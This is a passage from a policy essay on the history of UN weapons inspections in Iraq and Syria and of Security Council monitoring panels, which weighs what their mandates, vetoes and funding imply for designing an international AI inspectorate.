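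The Council endorsed the memorandum unanimously in Resolution 1154, and inspectors had made their first visits to all eight sites by early April. But Iraq suspended its cooperation with inspections on 5 August and ended all cooperation with UNSCOM on 31 October. The Council condemned both decisions by 15 votes to 0, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* (2003).

Iraq then promised to cooperate again. In December Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who had succeeded Ekéus in 1997, reported that Iraq had not kept this promise. Critics attacked the report, and Butler denied having written it to suit the United States, as the Acronym Institute records. On 16 December Butler withdrew the inspectors, and British and American forces began four days of bombing, firing more than 425 cruise missiles. The other Council members learned of the attack only after it had begun,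 according to CBW Events' *December 2018 selections* (2018). UNSCOM never returned to Iraq.

### Why access broke down

On 4 April 1991, the day after the Council adopted Resolution 687, Iraqi nuclear scientists received orders to hide weapons from the inspectors and move computer data, according to a PBS timeline. UNSCOM had expected mainly to check Iraq's declarations, but it ended up investigating the people responsible for the concealment. In March 1997 a special team inspected seventeen sites, most of them belonging to the intelligence services and the Special Republican Guard. Those organizations also protected Saddam Hussein, so what inspectors learned about them would have been useful to a government that wanted to remove him.

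UNSCOM's dependence on a few governments was a serious weakness. The commission had no satellites or intelligence service of its own. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and two governments shared satellite and aerial images. In 1998 more than 40 of the roughly 60 people in its New York office were on loan from governments. UNSCOM spent about $25–30 million a year, and the aircraft, equipment and staff it received free were worth roughly twice its cash spending. National laboratories tested its samples, sometimes with only one laboratory testing each sample, and Iraq disputed several of the results because it had no samples of its own to test. UNMOVIC later conceded that it had sometimes been hard to show that the loaned staff answered only to the commission.

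In January 1998 Iraq blocked a team led by the American inspector Scott Ritter and called him a spy. The United States rejected the charge, according to Reuters' *Chronology of events in Iraq crisis* (1998). CNN's *Iraq Weapons Inspections Fast Facts* reports that a year later, after the December bombing, the United States admitted that inspectors had conducted surveillance. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Iraq Disarmament Crisis Climaxes in Air Strikes* treats Iraq's claims about American spies on the inspection teams as correct, and adds that many of the targets bombed are "assumed" to have come from them.

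The claim about bombing targets is much weaker than the claim that some inspectors gathered intelligence for Washington. Neither claim, if true, would show that UNSCOM's findings about weapons were wrong. But inspectors need to be able to say convincingly that they work only for the UN, and after January 1999 UNSCOM no longer could. The same problem could easily arise in AI inspections. Knowledge of how a rival's data centre works has commercial and military value, and the governments most able to supply expert inspectors would benefit most from it.

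The permanent members also disagreed about what the inspections were for. France and Russia wanted to end them and lift the sanctions sooner, while the United Kingdom and the United States wanted to keep pressing Iraq to prove it had disarmed. In October 1997 the Council threatened in Resolution 1134 to restrict Iraqi officials' travel, but China, France and Russia abstained, along with Egypt and Kenya. Six days later Iraq demanded that the American inspectors leave. A Washington Institute chronology of the Council's responses describes a divided body that had grown "progressively more timid" towards Iraq.

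No permanent member used its veto to end UNSCOM's mandate or to block a demand for access. The Council voted unanimously to condemn Iraq as late as November 1998, a few weeks before the inspections ended. But its members could not agree on what to do if Iraq ignored its demands. Counting vetoes would understate how vulnerable a Council-created inspectorate is to the permanent members, because disagreement among them can weaken it long before any of them casts a veto.

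By then Iraq also had little reason to cooperate. In March 1994 its deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, threatened to stop cooperating, complaining that the Council had set no date for lifting sanctions. UNMOVIC believed that Iraq eventually concluded the sanctions would stay however much it cooperated. That fear was reasonable, because the United States could by itself prevent the Council from agreeing that Iraq had disarmed. In 1997 and 1998 the Council punished Iraq's obstruction by suspending its regular reviews of the sanctions, which made their lifting look even more distant.

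Yet this cannot explain why Iraq began hiding weapons in April 1991, only a day after the offer to lift the embargo. Iraq evidently wanted to keep some of its weapons or its ability to make them. A better-designed reward might have improved cooperation later but probably would not have produced an honest declaration at the start.

### Success or failure

The main evidence for UNSCOM's success emerged after it had left Iraq. Following the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that it had no remaining weapons of mass destruction. The Conversation cites this finding as support for the view that inspectors can verify disarmament with high confidence, even in a state that resists them.

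UNMOVIC's account gives another reason to think the inspections worked. Iraq secretly continued some banned missile projects in 1992 and 1993 but stopped them once the monitoring system was fully running. It resumed banned missile work only between 1999 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country. UNMOVIC was hardly a neutral judge of the system it had inherited. Still, Iraq behaved differently depending on whether inspectors were present, which is fairly good evidence that monitoring deterred it.

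The case for calling UNSCOM a failure is that in 1998 nobody could be sure Iraq had disarmed. Iraq had stopped the inspections, questions about its past programmes remained open, and UNSCOM could not confirm disarmament to the Security Council. Four years without inspectors followed. The remaining uncertainty helped the United States argue for the 2003 war, which it justified partly by weapons that turned out not to exist.

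UNSCOM did much to disarm Iraq but could not prove that Iraq had disarmed. A similar lack of proof would be more damaging for an AI inspectorate, because its main job would be to assure states that none of them was secretly training or keeping a forbidden model. That would also be harder to prove, because Iraq's destroyed missiles left wreckage that inspectors could count, while a deleted model leaves almost nothing to examine and a copy of it could fit on a few hard drives.

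### The conditions an AI inspectorate would lack

UNSCOM was possible because Iraq had lost a war, could not freely sell its oil, and faced states willing to bomb it.

The governments that host the leading AI developers, chiefly the United States and China, have not lost a war, so no ceasefire gives them a reason to accept inspectors on others' terms. The closest equivalent to the oil embargo would be cutting off the supply of advanced chips. This could put pressure on a country that imports its chips, but much less on one that controls part of the supply or can make its own. A long embargo would also encourage other countries to learn to make them.

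The threat of force would be the hardest condition to reproduce. It had to be handled carefully even against Iraq, which had no nuclear weapons. The Conversation describes Ekéus as effective because he chose carefully when to use it, so that Iraq often gave in before anyone attacked and the Council did not lose patience. Nobody could credibly make the same threat against China or the United States to get inspectors into a data centre.

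A smaller state that had lost a war might still have to accept inspection of its AI development. But the Council would have to agree on the terms. Duelfer, writing about how a war with Iran might end, finds it hard to imagine the Council setting up another UNSCOM.

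## How the Council redesigns and ends its own bodies

UNSCOM's mandate had no end date, so the commission continued to exist in law after its inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, though it had no access to the country. The Council took a year to agree on a replacement, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had the same rights inside Iraq but was much less independent of the Council.

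### A year of bargaining over UNMOVIC

In January 1999 the Council set up three expert panels under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim, and they reported in March. Council members were still divided over when to lift the sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Resolution 1284*, and they argued over the panels' advice for the next nine months. The United Kingdom and the Netherlands proposed a new commission, and the United States later softened their draft to meet French and Russian concerns, as the Washington Institute records.

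The Council adopted Resolution 1284 on 17 December 1999 by 11 votes to 0, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining. The Dutch ambassador complained that so many concessions had rarely earned so little. Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, warned that letting the text pass did not oblige Russia to go along with using force to implement it. The United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999) records both statements.

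China, France or Russia could have vetoed the resolution, but that would have left Resolution 687 in force, along with the embargo and, on paper, UNSCOM. Only a new resolution could change the embargo or UNSCOM, so the governments that most disliked the existing arrangement had good reason to let an imperfect replacement pass.

Several of the changes addressed complaints about UNSCOM. UNMOVIC would employ its inspectors as UN civil servants rather than borrow them from governments, and Article 100 of the Charter forbids UN civil servants to take instructions from any government. The UN would recruit them from as many countries as possible and train them in Iraqi culture as well as inspection. A College of Commissioners made up of sixteen outside experts would advise the chairman on policy and on reports to the Council. UNMOVIC's first chairman, Hans Blix, also promised that intelligence would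 flow only from governments to the inspectors.

These reforms made it harder to retain UNSCOM's experts, who knew Iraq's false declarations in detail. The Arms Control Association reported at the time that the final draft of Resolution 1284 dropped a passage explicitly allowing UNMOVIC to hire them. An AI inspectorate that refused staff on loan would have similar trouble getting experts, because the UN would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

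The Council also offered some relief from sanctions before Iraq had finished disarming. UNMOVIC and the IAEA would list the key remaining tasks in "clearly defined and precise" terms. If both bodies reported that Iraq had cooperated fully for 120 days once the new monitoring system was working, the Council intended to suspend the sanctions for 120 days at a time. The inspectors would judge Iraq by its progress on the tasks, whereas earlier drafts had demanded full completion, and Lavrov considered this change an important concession.

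Iraq could still not count on the sanctions being suspended. The suspension needed a new Council decision, as did each extension, so the United States alone could block either. China had wanted a favourable report to suspend the sanctions automatically, but the resolution made only the end of a suspension automatic. If the inspectors reported that Iraq had stopped cooperating, the suspension would end on the fifth working day unless the Council decided otherwise.

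The most lasting change was that the Council took closer control of the inspectors. With UNSCOM, the Council had set broad policy and left the commission to carry it out. UNMOVIC needed the Council's approval for its chairman, organizational plan and work programme. China, which accused UNSCOM of misleading the Council, demanded that the Council have "absolute control" over the new body, while the Netherlands feared micromanagement and paralysis.

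The first dispute came within weeks, when the Council failed in January 2000 to approve the Secretary-General's choice for chairman, Rolf Ekéus, who had led UNSCOM until 1997. *Resolution 1284 Gets Off To A Bad Start* (2000), from the oil-industry newsletter MEES, took this as a sign that China, France and Russia had given up their passive role on Iraq. Blix, a former head of the IAEA, took the post in March.

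### The inspections of 2002–2003

Iraq rejected Resolution 1284 and kept UNMOVIC out for almost three years. Blix's staff used the time to train inspectors, study UNSCOM's files and choose the sites they most wanted to see. In the autumn of 2002 the United States began massing forces in the region, and on 8 November the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441. Iraq accepted it five days later.

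Resolution 1441 gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to disarm. It required Iraq to declare its weapons programmes in full within thirty days, and it gave inspectors unrestricted access to sites and the right to interview officials in private. It also warned of "serious consequences". China, France and Russia said in a joint statement that the text ruled out any automatic use of force. The Congressional Research Service reprints the statement alongside the resolution.

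Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002 and lasted 111 days. UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no inspector had visited before, and the IAEA carried out another 237 at 148 sites. Trevor Findlay, a specialist in treaty compliance, points out in the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* that Iraq never refused UNMOVIC entry to a site. But Iraq delayed reconnaissance flights and made it hard to interview scientists without official minders. Blix told the Council that Iraq cooperated well on process but remained evasive on substance, leaving at least 100 questions unanswered.

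The inspectors found no sign that Iraq had restarted its programmes. They took more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples, and the results up to early 2003 matched Iraq's declarations, according to a United Nations report to the Council (2003). But they found a few empty chemical warheads that Iraq had not declared, and established that its Al Samoud 2 missile could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometres. Iraq began destroying these missiles under supervision on 1 March and had destroyed 72 by 17 March, according to the IAEA (2003).

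UNMOVIC withdrew its inspectors before they had finished their work because the United Kingdom and the United States were about to invade. It had visited only seven sites in the southern third of Iraq and had interviewed few of the scientists on its list. Even so, the American-led Iraq Survey Group, which had relatively free access to the country for more than six times as long, did not overturn UNMOVIC's findings.

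Two of the Council's permanent members made these inspections impossible by going to war, though the Council never voted to stop them. No legal foundation could have prevented those members from doing so.

### UNMOVIC's last four years

After the invasion, UNMOVIC had no access to Iraq, and the government it was created to inspect no longer existed, but UNMOVIC continued for more than four years. Findlay, writing during this period, put its budget at about $12 million a year and its headquarters staff at 60. The staff studied satellite images, traced equipment that had left Iraq, and wrote up what they had learned.

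UNMOVIC survived because its mandate had no end date and the permanent members disagreed about closing it. The United States wanted to close it. France and Russia variously proposed that it first give a final judgment on Iraq's disarmament, or that the UN keep its expertise for other cases. Iraq's new government, whose oil money was paying for the commission, asked the Council to end the mandate in March 2005, November 2006 and April 2007.

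On 29 June 2007 the Council finally ended UNMOVIC's mandate in Resolution 1762, by 14 votes to 0. Russia abstained, objecting that UNMOVIC had never certified that Iraq was free of banned weapons. Its ambassador said the sponsors had met enough of Russia's concerns for it "not to block this resolution", as Heinlein reported for Voice of America.

UNMOVIC's acting head, Demetrius Perricos, told the Council that ending the inspectors' mandate in Iraq meant accepting a "residue of uncertainty". He said that more than 7,900 pieces of equipment with both civilian and military uses were at known sites in March 2003, and that UNMOVIC had since lost track of nearly all of them. His statement is in the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007).

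### The proposal for a standing unit

By the time it closed, UNMOVIC had built a capacity the UN had never had before. According to Findlay, it had 383 trained experts on its roster, most of them working elsewhere until called, and eleven laboratories around the world had agreed to test its samples. After leaving UNMOVIC in 2003, Blix chaired an international commission on weapons of mass destruction, funded by the Swedish government. Its report, *Weapons of Terror* (Weapons of Mass Destruction Commission, 2006), urged the Council to keep this capacity as a small permanent unit.

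The unit would have had a core of professional inspectors who advised the Council on technical questions. When the Council or the Secretary-General asked, it would have assembled a team from the roster and sent it into the field. Blix's commission wanted the unit mainly for biological weapons and missiles, which had no international inspectorate. The IAEA and the OPCW already covered nuclear and chemical weapons, and the commission did not want a second inspectorate for those. Drawing on the experience in Iraq, the commission argued that the unit would be more effective if the Council formally made it a subsidiary organ.

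Findlay preferred a larger permanent body that would absorb all of UNMOVIC and that states could invite in to prove their own compliance. The Council adopted neither idea. In Resolution 1762, it instead encouraged governments to maintain similar expertise themselves, put UNMOVIC's sensitive files under strict control, and sent most of the commission's remaining money to Iraq.

The proposal would suit AI in at least one respect, because a small technical unit could keep up with changes in chips and training methods and have inspectors ready if a crisis persuaded the Council to send them. The unit would have no right of entry until then, so governments might accept it more easily than a full inspectorate. But they would be paying for inspectors the Council might never send, which is probably partly why UNMOVIC's roster did not last.

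### Which way the veto works

UNMOVIC stayed open long after its main work ended because of the Council's voting rule. A body whose mandate has no end date continues until the Council votes to close it, and any permanent member can veto the closure. An expiring mandate ends on a set date unless the Council votes to renew it, so any permanent member can close the body by vetoing the renewal.

UNMOVIC fits this rule but is a weak test of it, because no permanent member vetoed its closure. The sanctions on North Korea and Iran are better tests. In both cases the Council set no end date for the sanctions but gave the experts who monitored them a fixed term.

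### The North Korea panel

In 2009 the Council created a panel of eight experts to report on how well states were applying its sanctions on North Korea. The Council renewed the panel regularly, with Russia's support, until 28 March 2024, when Russia vetoed renewing it for another year. Thirteen members voted for the extension and China abstained. The panel ended on 30 April, but the sanctions stayed in force, as Lederer (2024) reported for the Associated Press.

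A few weeks before the vote, the panel had said it was investigating reports of arms transfers between North Korea and Russia, according to *Russian veto ends monitoring of UN's N.Korea sanctions* (Bottollier-Depois, 2024). Russia said the panel concentrated on trivial matters. Western governments accused Russia of protecting its own purchases of North Korean weapons for the war in Ukraine. Whatever the motive, a permanent member under investigation could end the investigation with a single veto. In 2017, Russia had ended an inquiry into chemical attacks in Syria in much the same way.

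Russia could not have lifted the sanctions so easily, because that would have taken a new resolution, which France, the United Kingdom or the United States could have vetoed. Russia's one vote therefore removed the monitors while the sanctions stayed in force.

In October 2024 eleven governments, including Japan, South Korea and the United States, set up a replacement outside the UN, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its first report dealt mainly with military cooperation between North Korea and Russia, according to a joint statement by the team, and a later one covered North Korean hacking and IT workers. Russia cannot veto the team, but neither Russia nor China belongs to it, and North Korea dismisses it as illegal and unconnected to the UN, as the Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says* reports.

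The replacement was possible because the panel had done most of its work from outside North Korea, by collecting and analysing information. Governments can do that without the Council's permission, and they could do the same for AI by pooling intelligence on chip shipments or large data centres. But if a Council inspectorate's mandate ended, its right to enter buildings would end too, and governments could not replace that right.

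### The Iran snapback

The Council once designed a procedure so that a veto would restore sanctions instead of blocking them. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions, and the Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231. Western governments worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to bring the sanctions back.

Their answer was the "snapback". Any state in the deal could notify the Council that Iran was seriously violating it. The Council then had thirty days to vote on a resolution to continue the relief. If it did not adopt one, the old sanctions returned automatically. France, the United Kingdom or the United States could restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution, and Russia and China could not stop them. Resolution 1284's five-day rule for Iraq was an earlier, simpler version, but it never applied because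 the Council never suspended the sanctions on Iraq under that resolution.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions relief won only four of the nine votes it needed, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia (Mishra, 2025, *UN sanctions on Iran set to return after Security Council vote*). A week later, China and Russia proposed extending the deal by six months, but their resolution lost by four votes to nine, with two abstentions. The sanctions returned that weekend. No permanent member had to use its veto, because neither resolution came close to a majority.

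China, Iran and Russia denied that the sanctions had returned. China and Russia argued that the three European states had broken the deal by failing to meet their obligations and reimposing national sanctions, and so had lost the right to invoke it. Russia added that the three states had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes. On this view, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, which removed Iran's nuclear programme from the Council's agenda. The European governments replied that their notification was valid, so only the parts of the resolution suspending the sanctions had expired (Security Council Report, 2026).

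The Council's rules do not require the two sides to take such a dispute to court. The European reading has in its favor that the procedure was designed to work even if other members objected. If a state could cancel the snapback by declaring it invalid, the mechanism would protect nobody. But Russia disputes whether the Europeans were entitled to start the procedure, and the votes did not settle that question.

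The dispute then spread to the bodies that were supposed to monitor the sanctions. The Council had created a committee with no fixed term in 2006, and a panel of experts to assist it, whose mandate needed renewal. If the snapback was valid, it revived both. In March 2026 China and Russia tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee. They lost by 11 votes to 2, with two abstentions, according to Reuters (2026). They could not block the discussion because the veto does not apply to votes on the agenda.

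China and Russia had more success inside the committee, which approves its reports by consensus. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), they objected to a report that the United States, then president of the Council, had drafted for the March meeting. The dispute also kept the Council from agreeing on chairs for its committees that year, including the one for North Korea. By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, told the newspaper that Russia was retaliating for the return of the sanctions, with China's implicit support.

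In September 2026 the Iran committee still had no chair, and nobody had appointed experts to the revived panel, whose mandate was due to expire on 26 September. On 17 September the United States proposed extending the mandate. Eleven members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the extension, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The committee remained in place because it has no fixed term, as The Citizen notes.

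This strongly supports the rule, because the same two governments opposed both bodies and could abolish only the one whose mandate was expiring. It also shows the rule's limit, since a permanent member that cannot close an open-ended body can still leave it without a chair, staff or reports. Where decisions require consensus, any of the fifteen members can do the same.

An end date would therefore be a serious weakness for an AI inspectorate, even though regular renewals would make a Council mandate easier to defend in law. The Council could limit this weakness by writing default rules into the founding resolution, such as letting the head of the inspectorate stay in office until members agreed on a successor. It could also include a version of the snapback, under which states might lift restrictions on a country's chip imports while inspectors had full access to its data centres, and the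 restrictions would return unless the Council voted to keep them off. But the permanent members would have to approve such a clause, and China and Russia would probably be reluctant after the events of 2025.

### How states can weaken a treaty agency

Resolution 1762 ended the mandates of both UNMOVIC and the IAEA in Iraq. UNMOVIC ceased to exist, while the IAEA, which the Council cannot dissolve, continued its work elsewhere.

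A treaty agency's members can amend its treaty, but seldom quickly. Amending the IAEA Statute takes a two-thirds vote of the agency's General Conference and then ratification by two-thirds of its members. In 1999 the conference approved an amendment to enlarge the Board of Governors, but by 2025 too few states had ratified it for it to take effect. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because a single negative vote at an amendment conference defeats a change to its main provisions, although a simpler procedure exists for technical and administrative changes.

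These rules make both hostile and useful changes to a treaty agency difficult. The Council created UNSCOM and within five months gave it the right to fly its own aircraft over Iraq. An AI agency might need new powers just as quickly, for instance if developers found ways to train frontier models without large data centres. Its founding treaty would have to leave technical details, such as the amount of computing power that triggers an inspection, to a governing body that could change them by majority vote.

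Withholding money is a faster way to put pressure on an agency. No member can veto the IAEA's budget, which needs a two-thirds majority, but a large contributor can refuse to pay its share. The United States, which pays roughly a quarter of the regular budget, suspended its participation and payments for several months in 1982 after the General Conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation.

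Members can also remove an agency's head. In April 2002 the United States accused the OPCW's director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, of mismanagement and called a special conference to dismiss him. Bustani had been trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, and he believed this was the real reason the United States wanted him out. The members voted to dismiss him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstaining. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not return to the post.

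The United States had to win a two-thirds majority of the votes cast to remove Bustani, whereas Russia needed only its own vote to end the North Korea panel. The OPCW also kept its inspectors and legal powers after he left. An AI agency would be more exposed to financial pressure if it drew most of its budget from the few rich countries that host frontier developers. Its founders could spread the cost more widely, or charge a fee on each advanced chip sold, so no single government could cut off the money.

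## When the Council gives the task to a treaty agency

When the Security Council wants inspections, it can create a new body or give a treaty agency a delegated mandate, meaning a task beyond what the agency's own treaty allows or requires. It gave such mandates to the IAEA for Iraq in 1991 and to the OPCW for Syria in 2013.

### What ordinary safeguards missed in Iraq

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited it twice a year. They saw only what Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre: two reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Iraq did much of its secret work in other buildings there.

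The safeguards system relied on states keeping their promises, so inspectors checked the nuclear material that states declared and did not search for more. Dillon and Baute, who led the IAEA's later work in Iraq, admit in *An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq* that the case was a serious failure of safeguards, but they blame the system's rules rather than the inspectors. They had an interest in blaming the rules, but it is hard to explain otherwise how a weapons programme went unnoticed on a site that inspectors visited regularly. The IAEA later tried to correct this weakness with the Additional Protocol, which gives its inspectors wider access in states that accept it.

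### The IAEA Action Team

Resolution 687 asked the IAEA's director general, then Hans Blix, to inspect Iraq's nuclear sites immediately. He had 45 days to draw up a plan to destroy, remove or disable everything Iraq could use to make nuclear weapons, and another 45 days to carry it out once the Council approved it. He also had to design a long-term monitoring system.

The Council addressed these requests to Blix personally, not to the agency's governing bodies. On 15 April 1991 he set up an Action Team that worked outside the agency's usual structure and reported to the Council through him. It began with three senior professionals and two clerks, but it could borrow the agency's inspectors and use its laboratories. A 35-member inspection team left for Baghdad on 14 May, almost four weeks before UNSCOM sent out its first chemical weapons team. Thorne, a member of the Action Team, says the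 agency's inspectors had a head start because they had already worked together.

The Council's powers let these inspectors go where safeguards inspectors could not. After the first team left, satellite or aerial photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha, which turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. In June a second team followed the discs to an army camp, where guards kept it out for three days while the discs disappeared. The team then arrived unannounced at another camp and spotted a convoy leaving by a back exit. The Iraqis fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed nearly a hundred vehicles. On 7 July Iraq declared three enrichment methods and almost 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the agency.

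Iraq still denied that it was trying to build a bomb. In September the sixth team found trunks of technical reports in a Baghdad office building. Iraqi officials took them by force and returned most early the next morning, but inspectors had hidden some papers on themselves. One was a progress report identifying a plant called Al Atheer, where Iraq meant to develop and build nuclear weapons. A second set of documents, from the programme's headquarters, led to the four-day standoff in the car park. An ordinary safeguards agreement gives inspectors a right to see a state's accounts of its nuclear material, but not its weapons research or its scientists' payrolls.

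The documents helped the team piece together the details of a programme that had cost more than $3 billion. Its two main enrichment plants were unfinished, but together they would have made about 20 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one bomb. In 1995 Iraq admitted that after invading Kuwait it had started a crash programme to make a first bomb from its research reactors' fuel, which was under IAEA safeguards.

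The team supervised the destruction of Al Atheer's main buildings and more than 2,500 pieces of equipment. It sent the last of the weapons-usable fuel to Russia in February 1994. The work took almost three years rather than the few months the Council had allowed. In October 1997 the agency reported no sign that Iraq retained any practical ability to make nuclear weapons.

### How the IAEA and UNSCOM divided the work

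The IAEA planned and led the nuclear inspections, but only UNSCOM could designate undeclared sites for them. Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, explains why in his SIPRI essay *The United Nations Special Commission and the Iraq Action Team*. Inspecting a site that Iraq had not declared touched on its sovereignty, and the Council wanted a body under its own supervision to answer for that decision. The work also risked spreading knowledge of bomb designs, and Ekéus thought the IAEA's governing bodies were poorly suited to running such operations. He was describing his own organization's role, so he may have understated the IAEA's abilities.

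The arrangement made the IAEA dependent on UNSCOM. When UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, the agency's inspectors left too, partly because UNSCOM provided their logistics, according to an IAEA report reprinted by the Acronym Institute.

But Iraq's ordinary safeguards agreement remained in force. IAEA inspectors returned under it in January 2000, 2001 and 2002, while Iraq was refusing to admit anyone sent by the Council. IAEA (2002) reported that seven experts spent five days on the 2002 visit checking sealed uranium at Tuwaitha, and that Iraq gave them the cooperation they needed. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix, said such visits were no substitute for the Council's inspections. They could show that the sealed uranium was still there, but not whether Iraq had restarted a secret programme elsewhere.

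### Destroying Syria's declared chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, during Syria's civil war, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed civilians near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on 14 September on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria deposited its papers to join the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day.

On 27 September, the OPCW's Executive Council set the timetable for destroying Syria's chemical weapons. Its decision, *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), required Syria to destroy its production equipment by 1 November and eliminate everything else in the first half of 2014. Later that day the Security Council unanimously made the timetable binding in *Resolution 2118* (2013).

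Syria had already agreed to apply the convention, so the resolution mattered mainly for what it added. It required rebel groups as well as the government to cooperate, and it gave inspectors "immediate and unfettered access" to any site and to people the OPCW wanted to question. It also authorized other countries to take and destroy the chemicals. Otherwise they would have faced a legal difficulty, because the convention forbids its members to acquire chemical weapons or transfer them to anyone.

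In the resolution, the Council promised measures under Chapter VII if Syria disobeyed, but did not name any. The Council would have had to agree on them later, and Russia, Syria's ally, could have vetoed them.

An advance team of 19 OPCW inspectors and 14 UN staff reached Damascus on 1 October, four days after the vote, and the two organizations formally set up a joint mission on 16 October. International Business Times reported that by the end of the month the mission had inspected 21 of Syria's 23 declared sites (the other two were too dangerous to visit) and Syria had destroyed its declared production equipment. The chemicals began leaving the country in January 2014. A Danish ship carried some of them to the Italian port of Gioia Tauro, where the American ship *Cape Ray* collected them for destruction at sea, according to Rappler.

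About 1,300 tons of chemical weapons material had left Syria by the time the OPCW-UN Joint Mission closed on 30 September 2014. Earlier that month, the mission had told the Security Council that 96 per cent of the declared stockpile had been destroyed. Twelve former production facilities still needed to be destroyed, and the OPCW stayed in Syria to deal with them.

The mission removed a large chemical arsenal from a country at war, which nobody had done before. But it could remove only what Syria declared or inspectors found. OPCW members later concluded from a sarin attack in 2017 that Syria had not declared everything. Attackers also used chlorine, a common industrial chemical that Syria had not been obliged to hand over.

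### The mechanism that named the attackers

After 2014 the OPCW had a fact-finding mission that could establish whether chemical weapons had been used in Syria, but not who had used them. In August 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the OPCW and the UN, to identify those responsible. Russia and the United States both supported it. Resolution 2235 required Syria to give investigators access to any place, person or material they reasonably considered relevant.

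The mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and the armed group Islamic State for others. On 26 October 2017 it also held Syria responsible for the sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun that April.

Its mandate was about to expire, and Russia vetoed three attempts to extend it:

| Date | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Renewal, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report | 11 in favour, 2 against, 2 abstentions; Russian veto |
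| 16 November 2017 | One-year renewal proposed by the United States | 11 in favour, 2 against, 2 abstentions; Russian veto |
| 17 November 2017 | Thirty-day extension proposed by Japan | Russian veto; the mandate expired that day |

Russia rejected the mechanism's findings and said the mechanism could continue only with substantial reform (Sanders-Zakre, 2017, *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe*). A rival text that Russia supported won only four votes. The fact-finding mission kept confirming attacks, but no international body was naming the attackers.

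### A team that no veto could stop

In May 2018 eleven governments, including France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, asked for a special session of the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties, where every member has one vote. The United Kingdom proposed that the OPCW's own staff identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Opponents put forward five amendments, none of which won more than 23 votes.

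The conference adopted the British proposal on 27 June by 82 votes to 24, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session* (2018). The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 71. China, India and Russia voted against it, but none had a veto. The British government later told Parliament that the decision filled the gap left by Russia's vetoes, according to Parallel Parliament's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2018).

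The OPCW set up an Investigation and Identification Team and paid for most of it from its regular budget. The team could investigate attacks that the fact-finding mission had confirmed but the joint mechanism had not reported on. Syria refused to admit the team's head, according to Dawn's *New chemical weapons team starts work to find Syria culprits*. The team still found reasonable grounds to believe, in its first report in April 2020, that Syria's air force had carried out three sarin and chlorine attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017.

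Russia's vetoes had therefore delayed the naming of attackers without preventing it. But the OPCW could punish Syria only by limiting its role in the organization. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) points out that OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, while action in the Security Council remained blocked.

### What each layer contributes

In a delegated mandate, the agency supplies trained staff, laboratories, and an existing organization and budget. The Council makes the mandate binding and can require access that the agency's members have not agreed to give. If the Council's part ends, the agency has only the powers its treaty gives it.

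The usefulness of giving the task to a treaty agency depends on the treaty. In Iraq, the IAEA fell back on checking seals. The OPCW could do much more because its members were able to vote for a new task and its fact-finding mission had kept collecting evidence.

The Council's role may also end only in part. Russia could stop the joint mechanism because its mandate expired, but Resolution 2118 has no end date, and Russia could not repeal it alone. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council cited the resolution when it complained that Syria had shut out the new team, according to HSToday. The OPCW was still reporting to the Security Council under the resolution in 2024. After Syria's government fell that December, the new authorities promised to cooperate, and OPCW (2025) again cited the resolution in its decision on the remaining work. Because the resolution was open-ended and the OPCW is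 permanent, the arrangement outlasted both the joint mechanism and the Syrian government it targeted.

But an agency's permanent budget does not cover everything. The IAEA had no money set aside for Iraq when the inspections began, and the OPCW asked its members for voluntary contributions for Syria. Dillon and Baute write that a lack of money often held back both the IAEA and UNSCOM.

### The cost to the agency

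An agency that depends on cooperation in most countries takes a risk when it acts for the Council against one of them. The IAEA tried to limit this risk in Iraq by reporting facts and leaving the Council to judge whether Iraq had complied. The OPCW could not do the same in Syria once its task was to name the attacker. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the OPCW's 2020 report was the first in which its staff formally accused a member of using chemical weapons.

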